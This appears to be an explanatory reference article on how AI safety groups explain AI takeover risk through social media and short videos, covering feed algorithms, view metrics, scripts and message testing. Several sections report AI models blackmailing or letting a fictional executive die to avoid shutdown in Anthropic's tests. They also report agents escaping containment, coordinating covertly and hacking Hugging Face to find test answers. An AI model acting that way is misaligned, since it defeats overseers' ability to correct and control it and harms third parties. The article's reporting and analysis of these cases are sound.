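# Explaining AI takeover risk to the public through social media posts and short videos

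## AI takeover as a subject for social media

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain irreversible control over the decisions that matter to humanity, against human wishes. Since 2025, several organisations that fear such an event have tried to explain it to the public through social media posts, short clips, YouTube videos and paid work with online creators. Before then, these organisations had mostly addressed experts and officials.

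An AI takeover puts AI in charge, so a dictator who used AI to seize a country would not count. A takeover doesn't have to kill anyone; people could survive it but have no further say in what happens to them. Existential risk is a wider term that means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, borrows a similar definition from Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. Many takeover stories feature it, but Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world.

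Researchers who take the risk seriously expect developers to build systems with long-term goals, think such systems may seek power to reach those goals, and see no guarantee that humans could stop them. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 to more than 10%. However, most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A researcher can reject claims of imminent danger and still want work done on the longer-term risk. Even 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, which ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, calls the empirical evidence "far from definitive".

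### How a post finds its viewers

The simplest route to viewers is the follower feed. TikTok's version, the Following page, shows only posts from accounts the user follows (Pew Research Center, 2024). This is a drawback for spreading an unfamiliar idea, because people who follow an AI safety group have probably heard its message already.

Most viewing now happens in recommendation feeds, where the platform picks each item by predicted interest, whether or not the viewer follows the account. The best public evidence comes from *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust case that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, won in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. The judge found that Americans spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Most Instagram time goes to Reels, the app's short videos, which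 come entirely from accounts the viewer has neither friended nor followed. On TikTok, users spend more than 70% of their time in the For You feed, which works the same way. Meta supplied the Facebook and Instagram figures, and low numbers for friends' content helped its argument that it competes with TikTok and YouTube. The figures may understate friends' share a little, but the court also heard testimony from across the industry that supported the same conclusion.

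TikTok (2023) says its feed ranks videos by what a user likes, shares, comments on and follows, and by each video's captions, sounds and hashtags. It treats watching a longer video to the end as a strong signal of interest and living in the same country as the creator as a weak one. A new user's feed starts with a few chosen categories or a general set of popular videos and adjusts from there. Follower count is not a direct factor, although accounts with many followers still tend to get more views. YouTube considers what a viewer and similar viewers have watched and enjoyed, and how a video performs when shown to people (whether they click, keep watching and respond well). Neither company gives the actual weights in these explanations, so they describe only the general principle.

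In principle, a clip about rogue AI from someone with 50 followers can reach many strangers. But predicted interest also limits how far it spreads. YouTube's *Decoding CTR & impressions in your Analytics* warns creators that a video on a very specific topic may do very well with everyone who cares about that topic and then stall because the platform runs out of such people. TikTok acknowledges the danger of a "filter bubble" and mixes in videos from outside a user's known interests. Whether takeover videos stall or reach a wider audience depends on who watches them, which the companies' descriptions don't show.

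People who search on YouTube usually want something specific, so they click on what they find at a higher rate than people browsing the homepage. But searchers need to know what to type, so search does little to reach people who have never heard of AI takeover. It is better suited to viewers who have just seen a headline about an AI system misbehaving and want to know more.

The court found that Facebook and Instagram users have become far less likely to post publicly and now mostly share content by private message. A clip from a friend may well get more attention than one from a feed, but creators can learn little about views that come from private messages. YouTube's reports to creators, for example, group typed-in addresses, signed-out viewers and unidentified apps under "direct or unknown sources".

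Finally, a group can pay for distribution by buying advertisements or using a tool such as YouTube's Promote, which sells creators extra views for a video they have already uploaded. Views that a post gets without paid distribution make up its organic reach. Views of a sponsored video are technically organic, because an organisation that pays a popular YouTuber to cover AI risk is buying the content, or a slot in it, and the platform distributes the video like any other upload. Outsiders cannot easily separate paid views from organic ones, since Google's *About YouTube ads and view metrics* explains that the public count on a YouTube video adds them together.

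### What a platform counts as a view

Platforms have no common definition of a "view". On 31 March 2025, YouTube loosened its definition for Shorts, its vertical videos of up to three minutes. *'Views May Be Higher'* (Shibu, 2025) reported that YouTube had previously required a minimum watching time and that the change brought it into line with TikTok and Instagram. Instagram made views its main measure for every kind of post, according to Martechvibe's *Instagram to Use Views as New Primary Metric*. TikTok's definition below comes from its glossary for advertisers.

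| Format | What adds one view | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YouTube video | 10 seconds of watching | Google |
| YouTube Short | Any start or replay, however brief | YouTube |
| Instagram Reel | Any start or replay | Martechvibe |
| Other Instagram posts | Each appearance on a screen | Martechvibe |
| TikTok video | Any start; replays do not count | TikTok |

A person who flicks past a YouTube Short in half a second adds one view to it. Meta counts a Reel as played after one millisecond, according to its developer documentation. YouTube still keeps its older, stricter count, now called "engaged views", and bases creators' Shorts earnings on it, but shows it only in the creator's private statistics. The public view counts of a Short from 2024 and one from 2026 are therefore different measures.

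One person can also add several views to a video by returning to it on different days. YouTube discards playbacks it judges low in quality, such as one person streaming the same video in several tabs, according to YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*. To measure how many people watched, YouTube gives creators an estimate of "unique viewers", while Meta's "reach" is the number of separate accounts that saw a Reel at least once. YouTube's "new viewers" are people who watched something on a channel for the first time in the chosen period. They could be mistaken for people new to the subject of AI takeover, but some may already have read books about it.

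Better measures of attention are based on time. Watch time is the total time viewers spend watching a video, and average view duration is that total divided by the number of views. Suppose a one-minute Short gets a million views with an average view duration of 12 seconds, while a 20-minute YouTube video gets 100,000 views with an average of eight minutes. The Short's watch time is 200,000 minutes, while the longer video's is 800,000 minutes with a tenth of the views.

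Click-through rate measures an earlier step: the share of impressions, or times YouTube shows someone a video's thumbnail, that lead to a view. It tends to fall as a video spreads. In an example that YouTube gives creators, a video first gets 10,000 impressions, mostly among loyal fans, and 9% of them lead to clicks. A week later it has 100,000 impressions and a rate of 3.5%, so clicks have risen from 900 to 3,500 even though the rate has fallen. The additional, less familiar audience therefore clicked on only about 2.9% of its impressions, roughly a third of the fans' rate. For a message aimed at people who have never thought about AI takeover, a falling click-through rate may be a sign that it is reaching them. Videos in the Shorts feed start automatically, so YouTube instead reports how many people watched and how many swiped away.

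Nearly all of this is visible only to the account owner. Everyone else sees the view count, which is one reason press reports and fundraising pages rely on it so heavily.

### From experts to the general public

Video explanations of AI risk are older than the current campaigns. Abramovitch, who helps direct grants through the funding platform Manifund, writes in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* that Robert Miles has made YouTube videos on AI safety for about ten years. When Abramovitch asked many people to name AI safety communicators, essentially all of them thought of Miles first, and a few said they had gone into AI safety careers at least partly because of his videos. A YouTuber who replied to the analysis attributed his prominence to starting earliest and showing his face on screen. This evidence concerns people who ended up close to the field. Miles and later channels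 such as Rational Animations, which uses large grants to help turn similar arguments into cartoons, served a comparatively small and technical audience. They seem to have been good at finding recruits in that audience, but it is much harder to tell whether they influenced anyone else.

The largest donors focused on elite institutions rather than social media. Over the past decade, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly through grants and nonprofits, to persuade these institutions that AI posed an existential risk. The spending helped train people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and other prominent figures signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The strategy had worked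 rather well at gaining experts' attention.

In 2025 and 2026, several groups turned to getting the public's attention. Jeffrey Ladish, who left the AI company Anthropic in 2022 and later started the nonprofit Palisade Research, came to think that there was now plenty of research on how AI can evade human control but not enough people to explain it. Others saw an opportunity in the growing anger at AI companies on both the American left and right. There was also a practical reason to work with YouTubers, since a single paid collaboration with one brought one group far more views than all the videos on its own channel.

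ControlAI, a British nonprofit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, pays established creators to make videos about the danger of AI takeover. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), another AI safety nonprofit, started a programme in 2025 to fund digital media on the subject and has since backed 30 projects. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to work on pressing world problems, now also produces a YouTube channel, AI in Context. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, is one of the oldest organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, and its turn to the public has perhaps been the most surprising. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a month-long camp in Berkeley in July 2026, which MIRI helped pay for, where nearly 60 creators had to post a short video every day.

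These groups and their critics disagree about what the public should hear. Some communicators want to tell the takeover story directly, including the risk of extinction. Ladish introduces himself to strangers in bars and airports by saying that he thinks everyone might die, and finds that they want to hear more. Others would start with AI harms that people already face or expect soon, such as job loss, deepfakes and scams. They can point to research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, which found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. A third approach, compatible with either message, focuses on who delivers it and works through creators who already have audiences. Still others think nobody should take the message about takeover risk to a mass audience, because the likely result is fear, ridicule or a partisan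 fight that makes sensible policy harder to pass.

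## Telling the takeover story directly

Communicators who open with the risk of extinction mostly argue that they should say what they believe. Jeffrey Ladish tells strangers, "I think we might all die," an example of what he calls "the real stuff". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he told a room of creators in Berkeley that it took him a while to work out how to talk to people outside AI safety circles.

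He also told the creators to drop the field's vocabulary. His two examples were "recursive self-improvement", which means AI systems building better AI systems, and "mesa-optimizers", which are trained systems that pursue their own goals, which may differ from the ones their developers intended. "No one will understand you," he said. He is surely right about the words, but a takeover video still has to put the idea behind "mesa-optimizers" into ordinary language, because it explains how a company could build a dangerous system by accident.

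Ladish tested his opening line in conversation, where strangers could ask him to explain it, but a viewer with the same question may swipe to the next video. His experience is therefore better evidence about how to open a script than about how to write the rest of it.

Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, has moved away from AI industry news towards narrative videos because, he says, stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Some of these videos describe ways that superhuman AI could take over the world.

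Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put their whole claim into the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Anyone" means that it wouldn't help if a more careful company or a friendlier country built it. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, and the size of that request is probably the best argument for directness. Someone who worries about deepfakes may support labels on AI images but has little reason to support a worldwide ban, so people who want a ban will eventually have to explain the danger behind it. The title also predicts everyone's death without qualification, which is harder to defend than Ladish's "might."

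A blunt warning can reach a large audience. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. His post passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Far fewer people saw Jan Leike's post when he left OpenAI in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune calls the two posts nearly identical, although Leike's complaint was about a company's priorities and Coxon's was about people's lives. The blunter wording may not explain the difference in reach, because more senior people had made some form of Coxon's argument at least four times since 2023, and he posted when the public was much readier to hear it.

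### The argument behind the warning

The argument that "we might all die" has five steps. Joe Carlsmith's paper on power-seeking AI takes dozens of pages to make a version of it. A one-minute script has about 150 words, or 30 per step, so it has to leave out most of the reasoning. Below are the misunderstandings that each omission seems likely to cause.

The argument starts with systems that pursue goals on their own. A chatbot answers a message and stops. An agent is a similar model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as sending an email or running code, receives the result and chooses the next action, sometimes for hours. People who make short videos tend to call both "AI", so viewers picture the chatbot on their phone, which can't take over anything, and dismiss the speaker as silly.

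The second link is that training shapes what these systems aim for, and nobody can reliably check the result. People give an agent written instructions, but training determines how it acts on them. A Species video about an Anthropic experiment, which a streamer watches in Asmongold TV's *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*, explains this quite well. The narrator compares the model to a student who takes a test over and over. A second AI marks the answers, and each mark nudges millions of numbers inside the model towards a higher score. Sometimes the best way to get a high score is to cheat. In one simulation, researchers wanted the fastest possible creature, and the algorithm produced a very tall one that fell over.

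Explanations for the public often stop at an AI cheating on a test. It is harder to explain how such a system could become one that keeps an unwanted goal after training and behaves well while people are watching. If a video skips this step, viewers may assume that a programmer gave the AI an evil goal, or that a programmer could just type in a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase "grown, not crafted" helps here. Researchers can look for unwanted goals by testing the model and reading its written reasoning, but *Agentic Misalignment*, the 2025 Anthropic study behind the Species video, warns that this reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the model's behaviour.

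The next claim is that many different goals give a system a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, which researchers call instrumental convergence. An agent can't finish its task after someone has turned it off, and money, computing power and access to other systems help with most tasks. The Species video includes a clip of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who says that models that want to get something done will know they can't do it unless they survive, "so they'll get a self-preservation instinct". If a shorter edit cut Hinton's reason and kept only the instinct, it would sound like an animal's fear of death, and anyone who doubts that a computer can feel fear could dismiss the whole argument. The argument doesn't require the system to feel anything, but it does require goals that reach far enough ahead for a shutdown to matter. A system that aims only to finish one short job has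 little to gain from seizing a data centre.

Human-like wording by itself may do less harm than its critics fear. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans neutral explanatory articles about AI. Some read that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to their views on several questions, including whether people might lose control of AI and who is to blame when it causes harm. Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, and their views did shift, so the survey could detect a change. A communicator probably doesn't need to remove every "the AI decided", but the experiment didn't test dramatic claims about motive, such as "the AI wanted to live".

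Viewers will also ask how software could overpower people, who have bodies and armies and can turn it off. It could break into computer systems, earn or steal money, and persuade or pay people to act for it. If a clip says only "it will be smarter than us", viewers have to imagine how a takeover would happen, and many will picture robots. But naming only one method suggests that blocking that method would solve the problem.

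The final link is the point after which people can no longer correct the system. Until then, a dangerous AI is a serious fault that engineers can still fix, but afterward copies may be running on computers that the developers can't reach. The Species narrator says that we are in a brief window in which AIs are smart enough to scheme but not quite smart enough to get away with it. If an explanation leaves out this link, every alarming news story looks like the start of the takeover, and some viewers will stop listening when they notice that nothing terrible followed the last few stories.

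### Scenarios, analogies, experiments and incidents

A dated scenario shows the steps toward a takeover in order. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional AI company as its systems improve. It has two endings: one in which the developers slow down and keep control, and another in which they race ahead and the AI wipes out humanity. AI in Context, the 80,000 Hours channel, turned the scenario into a film. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote a similar story, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), in which an AI deceives the company that trained it and eventually overpowers humanity.

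A scenario shows the audience how a takeover could happen, including how people miss their last chance to correct the system. But each extra detail makes the story easier to picture and less likely to come true in that form. Including a date is especially risky, because if 2027 ends without a catastrophe, some people will think the argument has been refuted, even though no step in it depends on the year. Critics also say that the AI in Context film left out important caveats about the forecast. Scenarios are also hard to fit into short-form content. Species has a 27-minute video with almost the same title as Clymer's story and another of nearly 38 minutes about *AI 2027*. A one-minute version has room for perhaps one scene, which explains very little by itself.

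An analogy can make one step in the argument clear in a single sentence, but it isn't evidence for that step. The Species narrator says that an adult is more likely than a child to get away with lying because adults are more capable, even if they're no more wicked. Another common analogy is a chess game against a far stronger player, where you can't predict the moves but can predict that you'll lose. These comparisons also bring in human motives, so someone who hears AI compared to people may come away thinking that it resents us.

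Experiments are more useful with people who think the idea of AI takeover comes from films, because a communicator can point to something a real model did. But researchers build the situation in which the model acts, so a fair account has to describe that situation, even though it is usually the dullest part of the story.

Communicators have had a real incident to describe since July 2026, when OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, exchanged messages without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions. Three outside researchers spent a total of six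 days at OpenAI, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), also describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days. One of the researchers later wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

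The incident illustrates the early links well. The agents worked towards a goal for days, cheated to reach it and collected credentials because these were useful. Some stopped working on their own tasks and sought access that might help the group. The incident illustrates the final link much less well, because OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the main model involved. The agents' aim was also much smaller than lasting control. Most of them already had the answer they needed but believed that the grader would want more, and OpenAI says the extra hacking did not improve their scores.

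"The AI escaped" is a good line for a clip, but it leaves out what people did, so someone who hears only that might conclude that nobody could have prevented the escape. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know that the board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

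The reassuring version of the story also has problems. In July, Fortune (2026) told readers that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. But in an extract from the agents' reasoning in OpenAI's August report, one agent calls the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized". At least one agent had raised the objection, and the intrusion still went ahead. A creator who relied on the July account now has a mistake to correct. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, recommends dated corrections, which preserve what the organisations knew and what changed. These are easy to add to a web page, but a pinned comment on a short video won't reach people who have already scrolled on.

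### A one-minute script

The sample script below was written for this reference. It has 157 words and takes about a minute to read aloud.

> In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. They got out of the test and broke into a real company, looking for the answers. I think AI could one day take control from us for good, and we might all die. Companies are building AI that pursues goals on its own. We give it instructions, but its actual goals come out of training, and nobody can reliably check what they are. Most goals are easier to achieve if you aren't shut down and have more money and computers. An AI smarter than us could get those by hacking, doing paid work, or talking people into helping. In July, people caught the agents and stopped them. A smarter AI could behave well until it had copies of itself where we can't reach them, and then we couldn't shut it down. Plenty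 of experts think I'm wrong. I'd like us to find out who's right before we build an AI like that.

| Link | What the script offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Systems pursue goals on their own | A plain statement, with the July agents as an example | How an agent differs from a chatbot |
| Goals come from training and nobody can check them | The contrast between instructions and what the AI "actually aims for" | How cheating on a test could turn into a lasting goal |
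| Many goals favour avoiding shutdown and gaining resources | One sentence, limited to "most goals" | The need for goals that reach far enough ahead |
| The AI has the means | Hacking, paid work and persuasion | How these would add up to more power than governments have |
| People can no longer correct it | Hidden copies and no off switch | Why nobody would notice the copying |

The missing step in the second row is the most serious. The script moves from the July agents, which cheated on a test, to an AI that hides its aims for months or years. A sceptical viewer could fairly object that the incident doesn't show anything like that. Another 30 words might help a little, but researchers also find this step the hardest to demonstrate.

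The first sentence could be shortened to "An AI escaped and hacked a company," which is punchier but leaves out that OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task. Ladish might prefer to start with "We might all die." The script starts with the incident so that a doubtful viewer hears a fact before a frightening claim, although this means it will soon feel dated. An editor would probably cut the line about experts who disagree before any other, but without it the script would present a disputed forecast as settled.

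### How AI in Context kept people watching

The team behind the *AI 2027* film thinks the film did well partly because people will keep watching a story. The team therefore looks for stories to which it can attach technical points and avoids pure explainers. The film opens with a strong hook, ends on an emotional note, and looks like cinema, partly because the producer came from the film world and the presenter used to act. The team also values the presenter's understanding of the subject and the serious researchers the film cites.

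After release, the team kept changing the title and thumbnail using YouTube's A/B testing, which shows different versions to different viewers. It considers this work crucial. It guesses that "grabby" words don't necessarily do better, and that withholding something to make people curious is only one of several options for a title.

These are guesses from two films, as the team admits. The average view covered 29% of the *AI 2027* film and 35% of the second film, about the day Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. The second film's percentage was higher even though the team thought its story weakened in the second half. A powerful ending can't have done much to keep people watching if most of them had already left, but it may have given those who stayed a reason to share the film.

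The 29% figure also matters for accuracy. If the average view covers 29% of a film, fewer than a third of views can have covered all of it. Most viewers will miss anything the makers save for the end, such as a caveat or the explanation of why people couldn't just switch the system off. One critic complained that the *AI 2027* film tells a story without making an argument. An argument would have to come early for most viewers to see it.

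### When "murder" replaced "blackmail"

Spartz's best-known lesson is that changing one word in a title can turn a video into a hit. He told the Berkeley audience that his video on the Anthropic experiment flopped at first, then reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper. Both the account and the figure are his own. Videos sometimes take off late for other reasons, so his story doesn't prove that the new word caused the success, though a large effect is easy to believe.

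In the experiment, Anthropic's researchers had 16 models handle email at fictional companies. In the main scenario, the model reads that an executive called Kyle plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs. In control runs with no threat to the model and no conflict over its goals, none of the models blackmailed anyone.

"Murder" comes from a separate test, which Anthropic calls "extremely contrived". Kyle is trapped in a server room where the temperature and oxygen levels will kill him. An automatic alert goes to the emergency services, and the model can cancel it. Anthropic reported results for ten models, leaving out any that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of control runs. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65%, GPT-4.5 in 7% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none.

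The word "murder" has some basis, because the models wrote out their reasons for letting Kyle die before they stopped his rescue. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, wrote that GPT-4.5 "decided to murder Kyle", and a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI says that models were willing to attempt "even murder". FOX 5 New York's headline, *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, is closer to what happened, since the models didn't trap Kyle in the room. The station also told readers that nobody yet knows whether models would behave this way outside a simulation.

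The bigger problem is that Kyle doesn't exist. The source list for what appears to be the same video still has the "blackmail" title, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*. That title was already misleading, because the victim was a fictional executive and the AI threatened no researcher. Changing "blackmail" to "murder" made the title more alarming and shifted the emphasis from the study's main finding to its least realistic test.

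The video's opening makes matters worse. According to the timestamps in the source list, the narrator of Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025) says 16 seconds in that an AI "literally tried to murder a company employee", but doesn't describe the experiment until 39 seconds. He also says that the researchers "didn’t even hint" at blackmail and, later, that the prompts were "totally neutral". The setup wasn't neutral. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, but Anthropic's researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two of the Claude models, and they arranged the emails to suggest that nothing else would work. That is a reasonable way to stress-test a model.

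Most of the video's numbers are right, and it includes some useful context, such as the finding that a direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. The narrator also says that the model blackmailed far more often when it "believed" the situation was real, but Anthropic says only that the model *stated* this, and warns that nobody can be sure what it believed. Ten minutes of the video give a rough but recognisable account of the study, but viewers who read the title and leave after half a minute will probably think that an AI tried to kill a real person.

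Anthropic's later paper *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. The researchers think the model treated the email scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, most likely from science fiction. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This explanation is harder to fit into a clip than a survival instinct, and it makes the original blackmail experiment weaker evidence that many goals favour avoiding shutdown.

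The video is also out of date. The narrator says that these are the "very same models that you use today", but every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Achieves Perfect Alignment Evaluation Score*. A model can still learn to pass one test and misbehave elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. A creator who uses the experiment now should at least say that it dates from 2025.

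Spartz could have kept the drama and been accurate with a title such as "AI let a man die in a simulation to avoid being replaced", though it might have drawn fewer clicks.

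## Starting from harms people already worry about

A video about AI and jobs needs to persuade viewers of less than a video about takeover, because many already think there is a problem. In Britain, seven in ten workers worry about the economic impact of AI job losses, and 57% of the public expect widespread unemployment, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. The think tank Futurion (2026) found that Swedes are most pessimistic about AI's effect on disinformation and unemployment. In an American survey, one of the two statements with the highest net agreement was that AI works "against the working man," according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. A communicator who starts with these everyday harms can postpone the hardest part of a takeover video, persuading a stranger that the danger isn't science fiction.

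Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this approach in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, one at Blue State, a campaign agency, and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously, but they think politicians will stand up to the technology lobby only if many voters care about AI, and that voters will come to care because they worry about their jobs and their children.

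Their argument also allows for a campaign that never mentions takeover. Anger about teenage suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. All of these would also apply to a system capable of taking over. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with the way separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into environmental policy. They admit this might fail, because lawmakers could stop at age limits for chatbots.

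A campaign can therefore leave out takeover if it wants audits, which it can probably win by talking about harms to children, but it still has to explain takeover if it wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

Voters may need less persuading that AI matters than they did in 2025. In a January 2026 survey of Americans by Blue Rose Research (2026), AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, but it had risen more than any other issue over the past year. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a later poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

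### Testing eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their advice on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. They wrote 18 short messages, three for each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. The questions asked which message would make the person most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and which least likely. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A theme scores above zero if people chose its messages as "most likely" more often than as "least likely".

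| Theme | Overall result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, and the most consistent across messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often picked as worst | Ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as worst | Ages 35 to 44 |
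| Existential risk | Lowest average | Ages 18 to 24, where it came fourth |

Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk did worst "across all demographics". In their detailed results, however, it came last or second-last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, who are probably a large part of a TikTok creator's audience.

In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A video about job loss might therefore win sympathy but lead viewers to learn a new skill instead of writing to a lawmaker. Messages about children seem a safer choice, since all three did well and concern for children crosses party lines.

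MaxDiff only ranks messages against each other. If all 18 had been useless, one would still have come first, and the existential risk messages might still have moved some people despite coming last. Nobody in the test actually signed a petition. The messaging strategist Anat Shenker-Osorio argues that most tests of this kind don't reflect how people meet a campaign, according to the summary of Cross Tabs' *Say What You're For, with Anat Shenker-Osorio* (2025). People scrolling on their phones see a message about extinction among unrelated posts, such as cooking videos, rather than alongside three other messages about AI.

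Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from about zero. A clumsy message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way, although Trippenbach and colleagues report that theme mattered more than style.

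They had also made up their minds about extinction messages before running the test, which they present as validation. Campaigners who write their own test messages can easily favour one side unintentionally. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) makes a more serious accusation against Blue Rose Research, that it used "leading questions and false choices" to test Democratic messages in a different AI survey. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, has its own position in that dispute, and the MaxDiff test shows no sign of anything so crude. Still, it would be useful for someone who favours the direct approach to write the three extinction messages and run the test again.

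### The most receptive groups

Trippenbach and colleagues also name two groups as especially receptive to messages about everyday harms. These groups come from an earlier Seismic survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, not from the message test. The researchers asked people to place themselves between pairs of opposing statements on 15 topics, then used a statistical model to sort them into 20 groups with similar answers. From these, the researchers looked for groups that worried about AI and were likely to vote, protest or sign petitions.

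"Tech-Positive Urbanites" are well educated, follow the news and use AI a lot. They are twice as likely as the average person to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians" are older, better off and more worried about society than about their own work. 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI. The researchers estimate that there are 20.2 million Tech-Positive Urbanites and 31.2 million World Guardians across the five countries.

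That makes them good targets for a petition. But calling them "receptive" is a guess based on their worries and habits, because the researchers didn't report how either group responded to the 18 messages. World Guardians already worry about existential risk, so they might not need a gentle introduction.

### Does the public really rank extinction last?

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports on a five-country survey. The foundation's announcement highlighted that 60% of people worry about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. Seismic's research is summarized as finding that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, but the announcement gave no such ranking. Existential risk came last in Seismic's message test, which asked Americans what would make them act. AI itself apparently came last in a list of today's problems,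 according to a comment under *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*.

Worry about losing control of AI is common. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of respondents share it in various polls, including Seismic's own, and that this is no lower than the shares worried about relationships and jobs. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, 69% of 1,509 American adults surveyed in summer 2025 said they were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans.

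When people rate a list of concerns about AI, they worry more about other harms than about takeover. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans who rated 16 such concerns in October 2025. Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Job losses ranked fourth. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, though its average score was still above "somewhat concerned." Researchers at the University of Zurich also found that people worry much more about present harms than about a future catastrophe.

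These rankings depend heavily on the list of harms each survey offers. Relationships with AI ranked above unemployment in Seismic's survey but came fifteenth in the one Travis M. describes, which asked about people bonding with AI companions. "Ceding more and more control to AIs" came seventh, six places above superintelligence, although it is arguably a slower version of the same danger. A creator could therefore talk about losing control before using the word "superintelligence".

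### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. They acknowledge that they inferred all three from research on other subjects and have no direct experiments on AI.

The first barrier is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people cling to their existing view of the world and dismiss whatever threatens it. "Everyone dies" would then get people's attention but lose it almost at once. Trippenbach and colleagues cite supporting studies on subjects such as conversations with cancer patients and advertising, but their own data fit the theory badly. Searches about AI and suicide rose sharply in August 2025, after news of a teenager's death, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which presumably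 also remind people of death, did better than messages about existential risk. A defender of the theory could reply that someone else's death is easier to think about than one's own, but this barrier still looks like the weakest of the three.

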